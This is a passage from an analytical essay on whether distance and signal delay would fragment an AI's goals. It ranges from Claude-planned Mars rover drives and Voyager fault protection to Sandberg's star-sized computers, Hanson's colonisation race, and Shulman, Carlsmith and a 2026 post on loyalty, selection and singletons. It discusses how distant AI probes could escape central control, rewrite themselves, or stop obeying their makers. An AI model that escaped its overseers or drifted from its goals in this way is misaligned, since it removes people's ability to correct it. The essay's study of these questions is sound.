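On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. JPL calls them the first drives on another world planned by AI. The claim applies to the choice of waypoints, the points where the rover takes up new instructions. The rover's AutoNav software had already been choosing paths between waypoints for years. Human planners normally place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

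The model ran on Earth, and the drives did not require it to be on Mars. JPL's engineers gave it pictures from orbit, slope data and their experience of driving the rover. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a route from ten-metre segments, revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, before sending them. JPL says the model made the route without input from human planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that drivers made minor changes afterwards. Ground-level pictures, which the model had not received, showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate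 the method will halve planning time. Two drives are too few to test that estimate or to show how often the model would plan a dangerous route.

The experiment automated work on Earth rather than moving a decision to the rover. Faster planning on Earth would shorten the rover's wait for instructions, but the signal delay would stay the same and make up a larger share of the wait. If planning took ten minutes instead of a working day, the signal's round trip would usually be the longest part of the cycle, and there would be more reason to put the planner on the rover.

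Researchers are testing models that could guide rovers on Mars. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that processes both images and language to score each part of a camera image against a written description of safe ground. The system converts the scores into speeds and finds the fastest path, without a stored map or any sensor except the camera. The researchers tested it on a physical rover on Earth and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers, but a person still had to describe what safe ground looked like.

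### What stays on Earth

Engineers on Earth also decide how the rover's software may change. They initially limited AutoNav to slopes of 16 degrees. Between 20 March and 24 May 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that AutoNav could not drive. A team on Earth ran simulations to find which limits it could safely relax, and proposed 14 changes to the driving software, which had not adapted on its own. Perseverance began using the new version in August 2025, with some features switched off because engineers had not finished testing them; the full-scale test rover at JPL had been missing some of its motors.

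The rover's ability to work out its own position went through similar trials. At first the rover calculated its position without using the result, so that engineers could check the process. In one trial, two calculations from the same pictures differed by a millimetre. A check on board caught the error before the rover acted on it. Engineers eventually traced such errors to damaged memory in the processor, which has no protection against radiation, and wrote software to avoid the damaged cells. Engineers on Earth had also designed the check, and they changed it when exact agreement proved too strict. The rover now accepts a new position only if separate calculations agree to within set limits, normally ten centimetres.

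### Voyager 1 and the two-day round trip

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the most distant spacecraft. The Voyager team told IFLScience that it should be one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. The answer to a question sent on Monday morning would then arrive on Wednesday morning.

Spacecraft with such delays depend on fault protection, a set of automatic responses that engineers write in advance. When most spacecraft detect a problem in an important system, they shut down nonessential functions and wait for instructions, according to MIT Technology Review (1999). These responses replace urgent commands from Earth, but they only keep the spacecraft safe until engineers can decide what to do next.

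On 16 October 2024, engineers commanded Voyager 1 to turn on a heater. The spacecraft should have had enough power, but the command triggered its fault protection. The engineers learned of this two days later, when they could not find the expected signal. They found it again that day, but on 19 October it seemed to stop. They concluded that fault protection had probably acted twice more, switching off the main transmitter and turning on a weaker one that the spacecraft had not used since 1981. Normal operations resumed about a month later. Voyager 1 departed from its latest instructions because it was following older ones, and a distant part of an AI can do the same without any change in its goals.

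People on Earth still make the less urgent decisions. The Voyagers are gradually losing power, and NASA decides which instruments to shut off, most recently in April 2026, according to EarthSky (2026). The signal's two-day round trip barely affects a choice that engineers can consider for months.

### Where the analogy with a general AI fails

The rovers and Voyager 1 show that signal delay can shift urgent decisions to distant machines while the centre keeps control of goals, software and recovery from serious faults. They support the steps about urgent events and local decisions in the argument that distance leads to fragmentation. They provide little evidence about the later steps, because they do not revise their aims. AutoNav can find a new route to a destination, but it cannot evaluate whether another destination would be better. Nobody has tested whether a general AI would keep its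 goals after what it learned around another star.

Spacecraft do not build copies of themselves, so they cannot evolve by selection. A fault that made a rover drive farther each day would not produce more rovers with the same fault.

Rovers on Mars also have no competitors. When Curiosity's team restricts the rover's activity for a sol, the mission loses a day of work. The rule "stop and ask" preserves the centre's control, and spacecraft can tolerate the lost time. Competition could make such losses more serious, until distant parts of an AI had a reason to abandon the rule.

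The centre also understands these machines unusually well. JPL can test a change on a replica before sending it, and a reply from Mars takes less than an hour. Even so, 3,000 test runs on Earth did not reveal the fault in Remote Agent. A general AI would meet many more kinds of situation, and if it had changed since leaving, a copy kept at home would no longer reliably predict its behaviour.

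## Planet-sized and star-sized computers

In a computer as large as a planet, signals would be delayed between parts of the machine, as they are now between Mars rovers and the people who direct them. Nobody can build such a computer, but several physicists and futurists have estimated what the laws of physics would permit. In 2001, two members of a futurist mailing list discussed whether the parts of a very large mind would turn against each other.

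### Size against speed

More matter can hold more memory and more processors. At a constant density, both grow with the cube of a sphere's radius R, while the time a signal needs to cross the sphere grows only in proportion to R:

t = 2R/c

Doubling a machine's radius gives it eight times as much hardware and doubles the longest wait for a message. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, the time a one-gigahertz processor takes for one step, so a signal could just cross a sphere 30 centimetres wide in a single step.

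In the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the futurist Anders Sandberg rearranges the formula to find the maximum radius. If every part must stay in step, the radius must be less than ct/2, where t is the length of a step, or ct/4 if one part must send a request and receive a reply. With nanosecond steps, the second limit is 7.5 centimetres. Under the first limit, a machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, nearly the size of the Earth, could run at no more than about 25 steps per second.

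Heat also limits a computer's size, because a computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. Sandberg calculates that a sphere of ordinary matter would melt beyond a radius of 29 centimetres if it produced 100 watts per cubic centimetre, and beyond about two kilometres if it produced as much heat per unit of volume as a human brain. Slower circuits produce much less heat. For one proposed kind of circuit, cutting the speed to 3% reduces the heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres.

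In a machine 1,000 times wider, slower steps give signals more time to travel, so each region that can stay synchronized is about 32 times wider. But the machine contains about 32,000 times as many of these regions. Sandberg concludes that such a machine gains computing power but becomes "less unified".

### Sandberg's three designs

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured unity with a ratio:

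S = L/(vT)

The ratio S is L/(vT), where L is the length of the system, v is the speed of its signals and T is the time it takes for one elementary step. S differs from the delay ratio because it counts one crossing instead of a round trip, and a single step instead of a whole decision. The human brain is roughly ten centimetres long, sends signals at 100 metres per second and has neurons that cycle in about a millisecond, so Sandberg put its S at about 1. For a microprocessor of 1999, S was 0.01 or less.

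He then sketched three giant computers. The crossing times in the table follow from the radius, and the other figures are his.

| Design | Radius | Power | Storage | Operations per second | Time for a signal to cross | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, a solid "Jupiter brain" | 9,000 km | 10<sup>10</sup> watts | 10<sup>47</sup> bits | 10<sup>49</sup> | 0.06 seconds | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
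| Uranos, a swarm around a star | 150 million km | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> watts | 10<sup>52</sup> bits | 10<sup>51</sup> | 17 minutes | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Chronos, a ball of quark matter | 100 km | 10<sup>39</sup> watts | 5 × 10<sup>61</sup> bits | 10<sup>85</sup> | 0.0007 seconds | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like material with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in the trillionth of a second that each of their steps takes. Each node has about 100 links, and one link in 100 runs to a distant part of the sphere. The volume of these long cables grows with the fourth power of the radius, faster than the volume of the nodes. The cables take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes, so the nodes form a crust 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of cables. The sphere stays at four degrees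 above absolute zero, where it can shed so little heat that nearly all its computing must be reversible, meaning that it almost never erases information.

Uranos consists of separate solar collectors and computers orbiting a Sun-like star at Earth's distance from the Sun. A message between two of its parts takes 660 seconds on average. Uranos has far more energy than Zeus, so it can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second. Sandberg suggested using the swarm for processing and keeping spheres like Zeus in orbit outside it as memory.

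Chronos is the most speculative design. Its builders would collapse a cluster of stars into a ball denser than an atomic nucleus. A body of that mass would normally become a black hole if its radius were below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relied on rotation to prevent this, but did not work out how fast the ball would have to spin.

A crust of the size he gives Zeus would hold about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> nodes, not the 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> he used to count operations, and his count for Uranos also looks much too high. But he said that each node would probably contain many processors, which could raise the total as much as a trillionfold. The crossing times do not depend on any of these counts.

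All three machines have very large values of S. Chronos is the smallest machine but has the largest value because its parts work fastest. But S describes the smallest steps, and a mind does not need to act as a whole at every step. Sandberg noted that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it.

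By the same rule, Zeus could think as a whole slightly faster than a person, and Chronos about 150 times faster. Uranos would need 17 minutes for a thought that takes a person a tenth of a second, so it would need about 27 years for a day's worth of human thought.

Sandberg thought that such a machine might still be one mind if it had layers. In the brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, while slower high-level systems step in when needed. People still feel unified, and often credit their conscious minds with actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectured that a mind with more layers could be much larger and "experience it as if they were doing things in realtime". He offered no model of such a mind. The analogy also concerns how unified a mind feels. The top level of Uranos could feel in charge of decisions that distant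 parts had made 15 minutes earlier without consulting it.

### Shells around a star

A larger, colder computer can also do more with the same energy, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Sandberg calculated that a single shell around the Sun could erase the most bits per second at a radius of 629 light-hours. He dismissed a shell of that size as impractical because of the material needed and the signal delays.

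In *Matrioshka Brains*, the futurist Robert Bradbury (1999) proposed a computer made of nested shells around a star, which would use the star's energy several times. It is named after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell would compute with the star's light at nearly the star's temperature. According to Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres*, each further shell would use the waste heat of the one inside it, until the outermost was almost as cold as interstellar space. Four physics students at the University of Leicester, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), estimated in *Matrioshka Brain* that the structure could have 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> times the computing power of the fastest supercomputer at the time, but would need more resources than are currently available.

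Using all the heat takes a lot of space. By Sandberg's formula for shell temperature, the outermost layer around the Sun would have to be about 176 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to cool to 30 degrees above absolute zero. A signal would take two days to cross it. Another design, by the astronomers Laughlin and Adams, would turn the dust cloud around a dying star into a computer. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives its best radius as 220 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and its maximum rate as 3 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. A signal would take about two and a half days to cross it.

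Bradbury accepted that no arrangement of the parts could avoid signal delay. In the mailing-list message *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, he argued that the best design depends on the size of the problem. A compact Jupiter brain might solve a limited set of problems fastest, while a Matrioshka brain, with its greater capacity, would be best for the largest problems. The kind of problem also matters. Delay barely slows a search of a trillion separate records, because the parts need to send their results only at the end. But if each step depended on the latest result from every part, a Matrioshka brain two light-days wide would complete one step every two days.

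### Wilczek's small thinkers

In a 2018 newspaper column quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek concluded that advanced civilisations would stay small if they wanted to be both quick and coherent. Light travels just over an inch between the steps of a ten-gigahertz computer, so thinkers working at that speed cannot be much farther apart if they need up-to-date information from each other. Rough Type's *AI*, a blog post about the column, quotes his view that such civilisations would expand inward and not outward, "where they'd lose patience waiting for feedback". Wilczek offered this as a reason why astronomers have not found any advanced civilisations.

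The one-inch limit applies only to a mind in which every step depends on the latest state of every part. Sandberg's human-speed mind could spread over 30,000 kilometres because it needs to act as a whole only about ten times a second, and a ten-gigahertz computer takes a billion steps in a tenth of a second. Wilczek's thinkers would have to stay small to gain speed, as Cannell had argued about fast minds on Earth, but a mind that cared more about memory or total computing power than speed might accept the delay.

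Readers of Centauri Dreams raised further objections. One said that a small brain can have a large body. Another argued, as Cannell's readers had, that one member intent on expansion would be enough to start it. A third thought that a mind that chose to become a slow Matrioshka brain would never displace its faster peers. Compact minds would have the advantage if speed decided every competition, but they could still be numerous and far apart. Wilczek's argument implies a limit on how large one coherent mind would choose to be, but not on how far such minds would travel, and it does not show that they would disagree.

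### The 2001 exchange about hostile parts

In November 2001, members of the Extropians mailing list discussed an article that said an interstellar voyage would take 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules. Bradbury replied, in a message that Charles Hixson (2001) quoted under the heading *Macrolife*, that the Sun gives off more energy than that every second. Bradbury thought it far more likely that civilisations avoid colonising because "colonies are likely to be competitors". In a message that August (2001), he had suggested that a Matrioshka brain in control of its solar system might forbid interstellar colonies.

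Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied on 16 November under the heading *Re: correction Fermi 2*. He called Bradbury's point very interesting but suspected that it came from human experience of tribal warfare. He wrote that if someone could show that a large enough internal delay makes the parts of any mind take hostile action against each other, every superintelligence would have a strong reason to collapse into the densest computer it could build instead of colonising the universe. But he did not see why minds would fragment this way, or why a longer delay would make it worse. Even if small differences in goals built up, he expected a central mind to judge the colonies worthwhile overall.

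Yudkowsky then listed what would have to be true for nearly all superintelligences to stay at home:

- Matter and energy are not conserved, so a mind does not need to spread to obtain more. A friendly mind would explore only to rescue civilisations that had not yet built a superintelligence, and an unfriendly one would have no reason to explore.
- Nothing gets around the speed of light, including wormholes.
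- A mind expects a distant offspring to diverge enough to be slightly worse than ideal, and would rather have no offspring than one like that.
- Rival civilisations are so unlikely to arise elsewhere that creating a certain competitor is worse than failing to find a possible one in time.
- No superintelligence can build a probe that deals with rival civilisations without thinking for itself.
- Fragments keep fragmenting, so a single split could multiply.

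The first condition conflicts with known physics, and the third is hard to believe without the first. A colony that used a star's energy to achieve nine-tenths of what its parent wanted would be worth having if the star would otherwise be wasted. Yudkowsky also said that the list described what the hypothesis needed, and that it did not sound right to him.

Bradbury (2001) answered the next day, first using a Mars rover to illustrate the need for autonomy. He then imagined a superintelligence copying itself into a neighbouring solar system as the two systems passed close together. The copies would begin with the same goals and moral outlook but diverge as their stars separated. Each would constantly create new data, and sending even a small fraction of it would require more and more resources. If they met again after a few billion years, they would probably not recognise each other.

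The copying itself could also cause trouble. If the original kept its most valuable memories and gave the copy the rest, the copy might resent the original. If the original divided them equally, the copy might become the more powerful of the two.

Bradbury still expected copies to cooperate from the start and to continue while the universe had enough resources for them all. He thought the danger from hostile machines would give them a reason to trust each other. Families of superintelligences might avoid diverging by choosing galactic orbits that kept them close together. Any serious conflict would come in the far future, when matter and energy ran short.

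### Does losing one train of thought mean losing one goal?

Sandberg's and Wilczek's arguments are about a single train of thought. They explain why a large machine must think slowly or in separate parts, but they don't describe any process that would give those parts different goals. Uranos could contain billions of minds that all wanted the same thing even though they never talked to each other.

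Bradbury described such a process, but it mainly changes what the copies know and think about. He wrote that their goals might differ in which ideas they chose to explore, and he doubted that they would become as different from one another as the alien species in *Star Trek*. Similarly, two astronomers who study different galaxies for 40 years end up with different knowledge and interests, but they may still agree about what astronomy is for.

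His prediction of conflict over scarce resources depends on what kind of goal the copies have. If each wants to keep itself running, they are rivals from the moment of copying, however close together they are, because each is trying to preserve a different mind. If they want the same state of the world, such as the largest possible number of solved mathematical problems, scarcity gives them a reason to divide the work sensibly. Delay would make that harder, but it would not by itself make them enemies.

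Delay matters more if the parts can change their goals by thinking. The longest round trip across Zeus lasts 0.12 seconds, or 120 billion steps of its nodes. A human brain, at a millisecond per cycle, would take nearly four years to complete as many. On the same scale, the longest round trip across Uranos corresponds to about 63,000 years. These figures overstate the opportunity for change, because a node's step accomplishes less than a neuron's cycle. Still, they suggest that a part of Uranos running at full speed could do a great deal of thinking before anyone corrected it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question about why longer delays would increase fragmentation. Longer delays give a change of goal more time to develop, although something else has to start it.

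## Hanson's model of an interstellar colonisation race

People or machines that settle a galaxy could end up living in a way none of their founders wanted, even if no colonist ever changed its goals. If the first colonists differ in how fast they expand, and nobody can restrain the fast ones, the fastest will take over the frontier. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wrote about humanity's descendants and aliens, but his colonists could equally be probes controlled by an AI.

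### Oases and seeds

Hanson pictures space as a desert dotted with "oases", such as stars, with useful resources. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which builds more seeds and launches them towards other oases. Colonists decide what kind of oasis to settle, how long to stay before launching, and how far and how fast to send the seeds. They also decide how much "hardness" to give the seeds, meaning protection against dust, cosmic rays and internal failures. Faster or harder seeds take more resources, so a colony can launch fewer of them.

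The model rests on several assumptions:

- Nothing travels faster than light.
- The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce property rights in empty oases against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- Technology has stopped improving, and all colonists have the same technology.
- Colonists' values are diverse or changeable, and colonies are independent enough to act on them.
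- The expansion has lasted long enough for the fastest colonists to dominate its edge.

An AI that gave every probe the same unchanging plan would lack the diversity that Hanson's model requires. The model therefore applies to a single AI only if its parts come to differ or it has rivals.

### The fastest frontier that can last

Suppose a colony grows for s years, then sends its seeds x light-years at speed v. The expected number of seeds that survive the flight is

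G = R(s) / (C × A)

R(s) is the amount of resources a colony can use for seeds after s years, and C is the amount each seed requires, so the colony launches R(s)/C seeds. A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive, and it increases with distance. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and A is 100, then G is 10.

Each generation takes T = s + x/v years and moves the frontier x light-years, so the frontier advances at speed x/T. Hanson's central result is that colonists at the leading edge follow the strategy with the largest x/T for which G is at least 1.

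G is the average number of seeds from each colony that survive to found another. If G were below 1, the colonists at the edge would die out. If G were 10, some colonists could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, accept fewer survivors and pull ahead. Their descendants would then form the leading edge, and others could overtake them in the same way until G fell to 1. So G is exactly 1 at the fastest speed.

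The table illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. Seeds fly at half the speed of light and fail at a constant rate of 0.1 per light-year, so about 9.5% of those still flying are lost in each light-year. Each colony sends its seeds as far as it can while expecting one to survive.

| Years spent at the star | Seeds launched | Length of flight | Years per generation | Frontier speed (fraction of light speed) |
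|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 23 light-years | 146 | 0.158 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 69 light-years | 338 | 0.204 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 92 light-years | 584 | 0.158 |

The colony that launches after 100 years has too few seeds to fly far, and the one that waits 400 years loses more time than it gains from longer flights. If the 200-year colony made flights of 46 light-years, ten seeds would survive instead of one, but its frontier would slow to 0.158 of the speed of light. Growth in the example slows after year 200, which fits Hanson's result that, when seeds fail at a constant rate, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until local growth has begun to slow.

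In general, the best frontier speed w satisfies

1/w = 1/v + m/g

where m is the rate at which seeds fail per light-year at the end of the flight and g is the rate at which the colony's resources are growing when it launches. Flying one light-year farther adds 1/v years of travel. It also adds about m/g years of growth, because the colony must build extra seeds to make up for the extra losses. The frontier therefore always moves more slowly than the seeds.

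Most seeds die, so sturdiness is extremely valuable. If seeds fail at a constant rate, halving that rate reduces A to its square root. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

### Why variety is enough

Suppose two cultures leave the same star with the technology in the table. One prefers to spend 400 years at each star, and the other leaves after 200. After 10,000 years, the slower culture has advanced about 1,580 light-years and the faster one about 2,040. All the colonies at the leading edge belong to the faster culture, which will also be first to reach the empty stars beyond. Nobody has conquered the slower culture or changed its preferences, but it has no influence over the frontier.

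In Hanson's model, selection acts on deliberate strategies and needs no copying errors. Reliable copying strengthens it, because a successful strategy then lasts from one generation to the next.

For an AI, the variety could come from a rival's probes, from what different colonies learn, or from a centre that deliberately tried several designs. If a centre sent out both cautious and bold probes to see which did better, it might find thousands of years later that bold probes occupied the whole frontier.

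### Behind the frontier

Chance causes some seeds to fall behind the leading edge, where many of the best oases are already taken. Hanson calculates the value U of landing at a given place and time by choosing the strategy that maximises

U = G × Q × U′

Here Q is the probability that a surviving seed finds an unoccupied oasis, and U′ is the value of landing where the next generation will land. Hanson finds that later generations stay longer at each oasis and on average fall further behind. If the seeds' hardness is fixed, later generations also send out more seeds at lower speeds. But there is a limit to how slowly they will let an oasis grow, so they leave the poorest oases alone.

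Hanson compares the result of the race to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In his model, colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and hurry on, and few stay to build lasting civilisations. This could explain why astronomers see so many unused resources. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. However, the model also predicts a visible wall of new colonies at some distance, and perhaps debris nearby, and nobody has observed either.

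Hanson says the model's most serious omission may be slower colonists with different preferences, who might follow the first wave and use what it left. The volume a wave can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so a second wave from the same origin moving 79% as fast would reach about half the first wave's volume. Slower colonists would have no influence at the frontier but could inhabit much of the territory behind it.

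### What Hanson changed in 2008

In a 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson used the same model to describe humanity's descendants a million years from now. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of those descendants. The chapter says much more than the paper about whether a central authority could prevent the race.

Hanson accepts that a strong and stable government could, in principle, control the expansion if it ensured for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same "personality", meaning their goals and habits of behaviour. If every colonist wanted to go slowly, the expansion would be slow. The crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, later and better-equipped expeditions can overrun colonies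 that break the rules. Once growth and invention slow, punishment becomes harder. Colonists far enough ahead can act almost independently of the centre, and competition can no longer be contained.

In the 1998 model, colonists with the right incentives wait for growth at home to slow before they leave. In the 2008 chapter, this is also when a central authority begins to lose its power to punish them. Together, the two works suggest that the authority would have to prevent variety before the main departure, or send its own colonists first.

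Hanson also wrote that selection needs enough generations, enough variation between personalities, and personalities that remain stable across generations. He thought one or two colonists determined to win the race, whatever the sacrifice, could be enough if the competition lasted for many generations.

Hanson's picture of the settled region changed more. Leaving a few colonists behind at an oasis far from the frontier takes few resources, so selection acts only weakly against it. Those who stay could develop the oasis and send seeds to deserted ones nearby, and the region would become "lively and full" rather than empty. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would not be worth the effort, so the first residents could stay indefinitely, although long-range weapons might still destroy them. Who lives there would depend largely on somewhat arbitrary choices their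 ancestors made while passing through.

Cooperation can also help colonists in the race. Those along one path of expansion could form a "thread" that excluded outsiders and avoided sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that performed better would occupy a growing share of the frontier. Selection can therefore favour some kinds of loyalty, at least between neighbours.

### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, argued that selection for speed need not select against good aims. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can behave almost exactly like the Locusts, expanding at nearly maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available,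 and only then use their resources to support happy lives.

The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry extra instructions for what to do after the race, but Shulman thought these would weigh almost nothing. Every probe needs an AI, astronomical data and a vast library of technology, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and the instructions might add one part in a billion. Because a probe's engines, shielding and factories would weigh far more than its memory, he suggested that the instructions might slow expansion by only a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years, a smaller effect than that of differences in the spacing of stars.

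He added that even a tiny disadvantage would be decisive in an endless race, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, and over that distance a disadvantage of a trillionth is too small to matter.

Hanson's colonists waste resources to go faster, and Shulman's Eudaimonians would do the same early on. Dismantling a solar system to send a few more seeds is worthwhile if it wins many more solar systems. The payoff falls as the universe fills up, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to dismantle the last solar systems they reached.

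One reader replied that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Shulman's probes must also need few resources to hold what they take, since a civilisation that stopped racing in order to enjoy its stars would otherwise have to use them for defence.

Speed alone need not destroy the shared goal of a single AI. If every colony had the same goal and raced for the same reason, the frontier would behave as Hanson predicts without any colony becoming disloyal, because selection acts on what colonists do, and a loyal probe can do the same things as a selfish one.

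Remmelt, an AI safety writer who quotes Shulman's argument at length, objects that the instructions must govern a probe that learns. He says a probe must be adaptable to found colonies in unfamiliar places, and its makers could not check newly learned code against an original copy. He also distinguishes a stored library, which is merely large, from a system that changes as it interacts with its surroundings. A correspondent whose messages Remmelt reproduces adds that the probe would have to preserve an unused instruction throughout the race, recognise when the race was over, and then obey the instruction despite all the habits that had made the probe successful. The correspondent doubts that an instruction that could do this would be lightweight.

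Shulman had answered part of this by arguing that error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damage to stored data, would keep the original program available for eons to judge later changes. They would not prevent every change that came from learning, but he thought those changes might preserve a probe's good or bad properties for other reasons, which Remmelt's quotation does not include. The disagreement is about whether an old program can reliably judge a newer and possibly more capable one, and the small size of the instructions does not settle that.

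### The price of loyalty

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) groups arguments like Shulman's under Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever their competitors do and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail in important ways. Agents that care less about value drift don't have to spend effort preventing it. Others may be willing to lie or steal, have no vulnerable humans to protect, or rush ahead without reflecting. A loyal probe could face several of these disadvantages long before it reached its destination.

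Waiting for permission can slow expansion the most. In the example above, a colony could ask its parent colony for permission to launch as soon as it landed. The parent is 69 light-years away, so the answer would arrive after 138 years, without delaying the launch at 200 years. But if the colony had to ask the home star from 1,000 light-years away, the answer would take 2,000 years. Each generation would last about 2,140 years instead of 338, and the frontier would slow from 0.204 to 0.032 of the speed of light. A rival that did not ask would expand about six times faster.

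Shulman suggested an arrangement that would use fewer resources, in which probes keep spreading outward and orders follow by radio. An order sent when the frontier was 1,000 light-years away would take about 1,260 years to reach it if the frontier moved at 0.204 of the speed of light, and 100,000 years if it moved at 0.99 of the speed of light. The centre would still depend on colonists being willing to obey after so long.

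To keep its probes loyal, the centre might forbid them to rewrite themselves or build more capable successors, and require each colony to inspect the seeds it launched. Remmelt argues that designs free to change would use resources better and multiply faster. If a single group launched such a design, variety would again arise by choice rather than accident, and that group could outcompete all the loyal ones unless they adopted its advantages and gave up some of their safeguards.

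Nobody knows what share of a colony's resources loyalty would take, but even a small share would be much larger than Shulman's trillionth. Suppose that inspections used 1% of the resources for seeds in the example, so that a colony launched 990 seeds instead of 1,000. Its flights would be a tenth of a light-year shorter and its frontier about 0.09% slower. After crossing the Milky Way, which is 100,000 light-years wide, it would be about 86 light-years behind a rival without inspections, little more than the length of one flight. Over ten billion light-years it would fall 8.6 million light-years behind, more than three times the distance to Andromeda. Inspections on this scale would hardly matter within a galaxy, but could decide who reached distant galaxies first.

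Loyalty could also bring a net benefit, because colonies with a shared goal can avoid racing each other to the same star, as Hanson's cooperating threads do. If 5% of seeds would otherwise be lost to such collisions, a 1% loss to inspection would be worthwhile. Neither Hanson nor Shulman estimates both the losses from inspection and the gains from cooperation.

### Rivals that cannot bargain

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse when they discuss competition. The first is a wasteful race, such as the one Hanson describes, in which all the competitors would prefer to go more slowly. They can solve this by coordinating, if they can make credible commitments. The second arises when a competitor has an advantage because of what it values. Carlsmith's example is a locust-like agent that burns resources for the sake of burning them. It has no reason to agree to slow down,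 because it is already doing what it wants.

This weakens Shulman's claim that patient colonists can match the Locusts. A patient civilisation would burn a galaxy for speed only if it valued the territory gained more than the galaxy. Locusts would burn an entire galaxy to go 1% faster, as in Carlsmith's illustration, even where the patient civilisation would not. Shulman answers that such opportunities shrink as the accessible universe fills. He may be right, but that depends on how much speed extra fuel can add near the limits of physics, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert on this.

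He also worries that if attackers have an advantage in space, colonies must build weapons to keep up with locusts that enjoy building them. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter gave only a brief argument, that distant places take many resources to reach in time, so whoever arrives first can defend them with few. The most efficient large structures might be an exception, because they could not dodge attacks.

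The usual solution is to prevent locusts from arising or growing powerful, perhaps by banning their creation or limiting colonisation and reproduction. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a lot of this control, but he finds it frightening because a power able to enforce such limits could also become tyrannical or stop all growth and learning. It would also have to prevent competition within itself.

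### Selection inside a singleton

A 2026 LessWrong post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, prompted an argument about whether this internal competition can ever end. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The post accepts that such minds are possible but predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence and keeping their options open. An agent devoted to paperclips would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to keep translating its goal into new terms as its understanding of the world changed, while resisting changes that would make it more competitive.

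The essay *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a simpler version of this argument. An AI that did not waste effort on useless paperclips would eventually displace its rivals and become the only AI, "until it fragmented into multiple competing AIs". Shulman's reply applies here too, since a patient AI can postpone making paperclips until it has won. The work of translating the goal is harder to postpone, because the AI must keep its goal intact throughout the race.

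The 2026 author considers the strongest objection to be lock-in, in which a feature of the future has become very unlikely to change. An AI with a trivial goal might need to win only once and could then stop all competition. The author replies that such an AI would still need intelligence to monitor threats, repair itself and police its descendants.

In the comments, a reader suggested that being a singleton might not be that hard. The largest organisations on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources, and a stable singleton might exist before space expansion begins. It would then spread into fairly similar environments, which would put less pressure on its parts to differ. The author replied with a weaker concept, the "Lonelyton", which controls its domain without being permanent or unchanging. Rome and the British Empire were earlier examples, relative to the smaller worlds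 they ruled. The author argued that a Lonelyton must keep becoming more intelligent, or it will stagnate and break up, and selection will resume among its parts.

The examples do not show that a singleton would end the same way. Rome had enemies beyond its borders and rulers who died, and its provinces could support armies of their own. An AI singleton might have none of these weaknesses. Hard problems would give it a reason to become more capable, but not necessarily to change its goals. If it copied itself accurately and controlled the growth of its parts, it could prevent selection among them, as Bostrom expected.

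Distance makes that control harder in the way Hanson described in 2008, so the parts near the frontier would have to police each other. The 2026 post concedes that evidence of self-modifying systems protecting their inherited goals would count against its argument, as would a singleton that fixed its goal before selection could act. Hanson's model allows for such a singleton, provided it forms before its colonists can escape its control.

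## Copying errors in self-replicating probes

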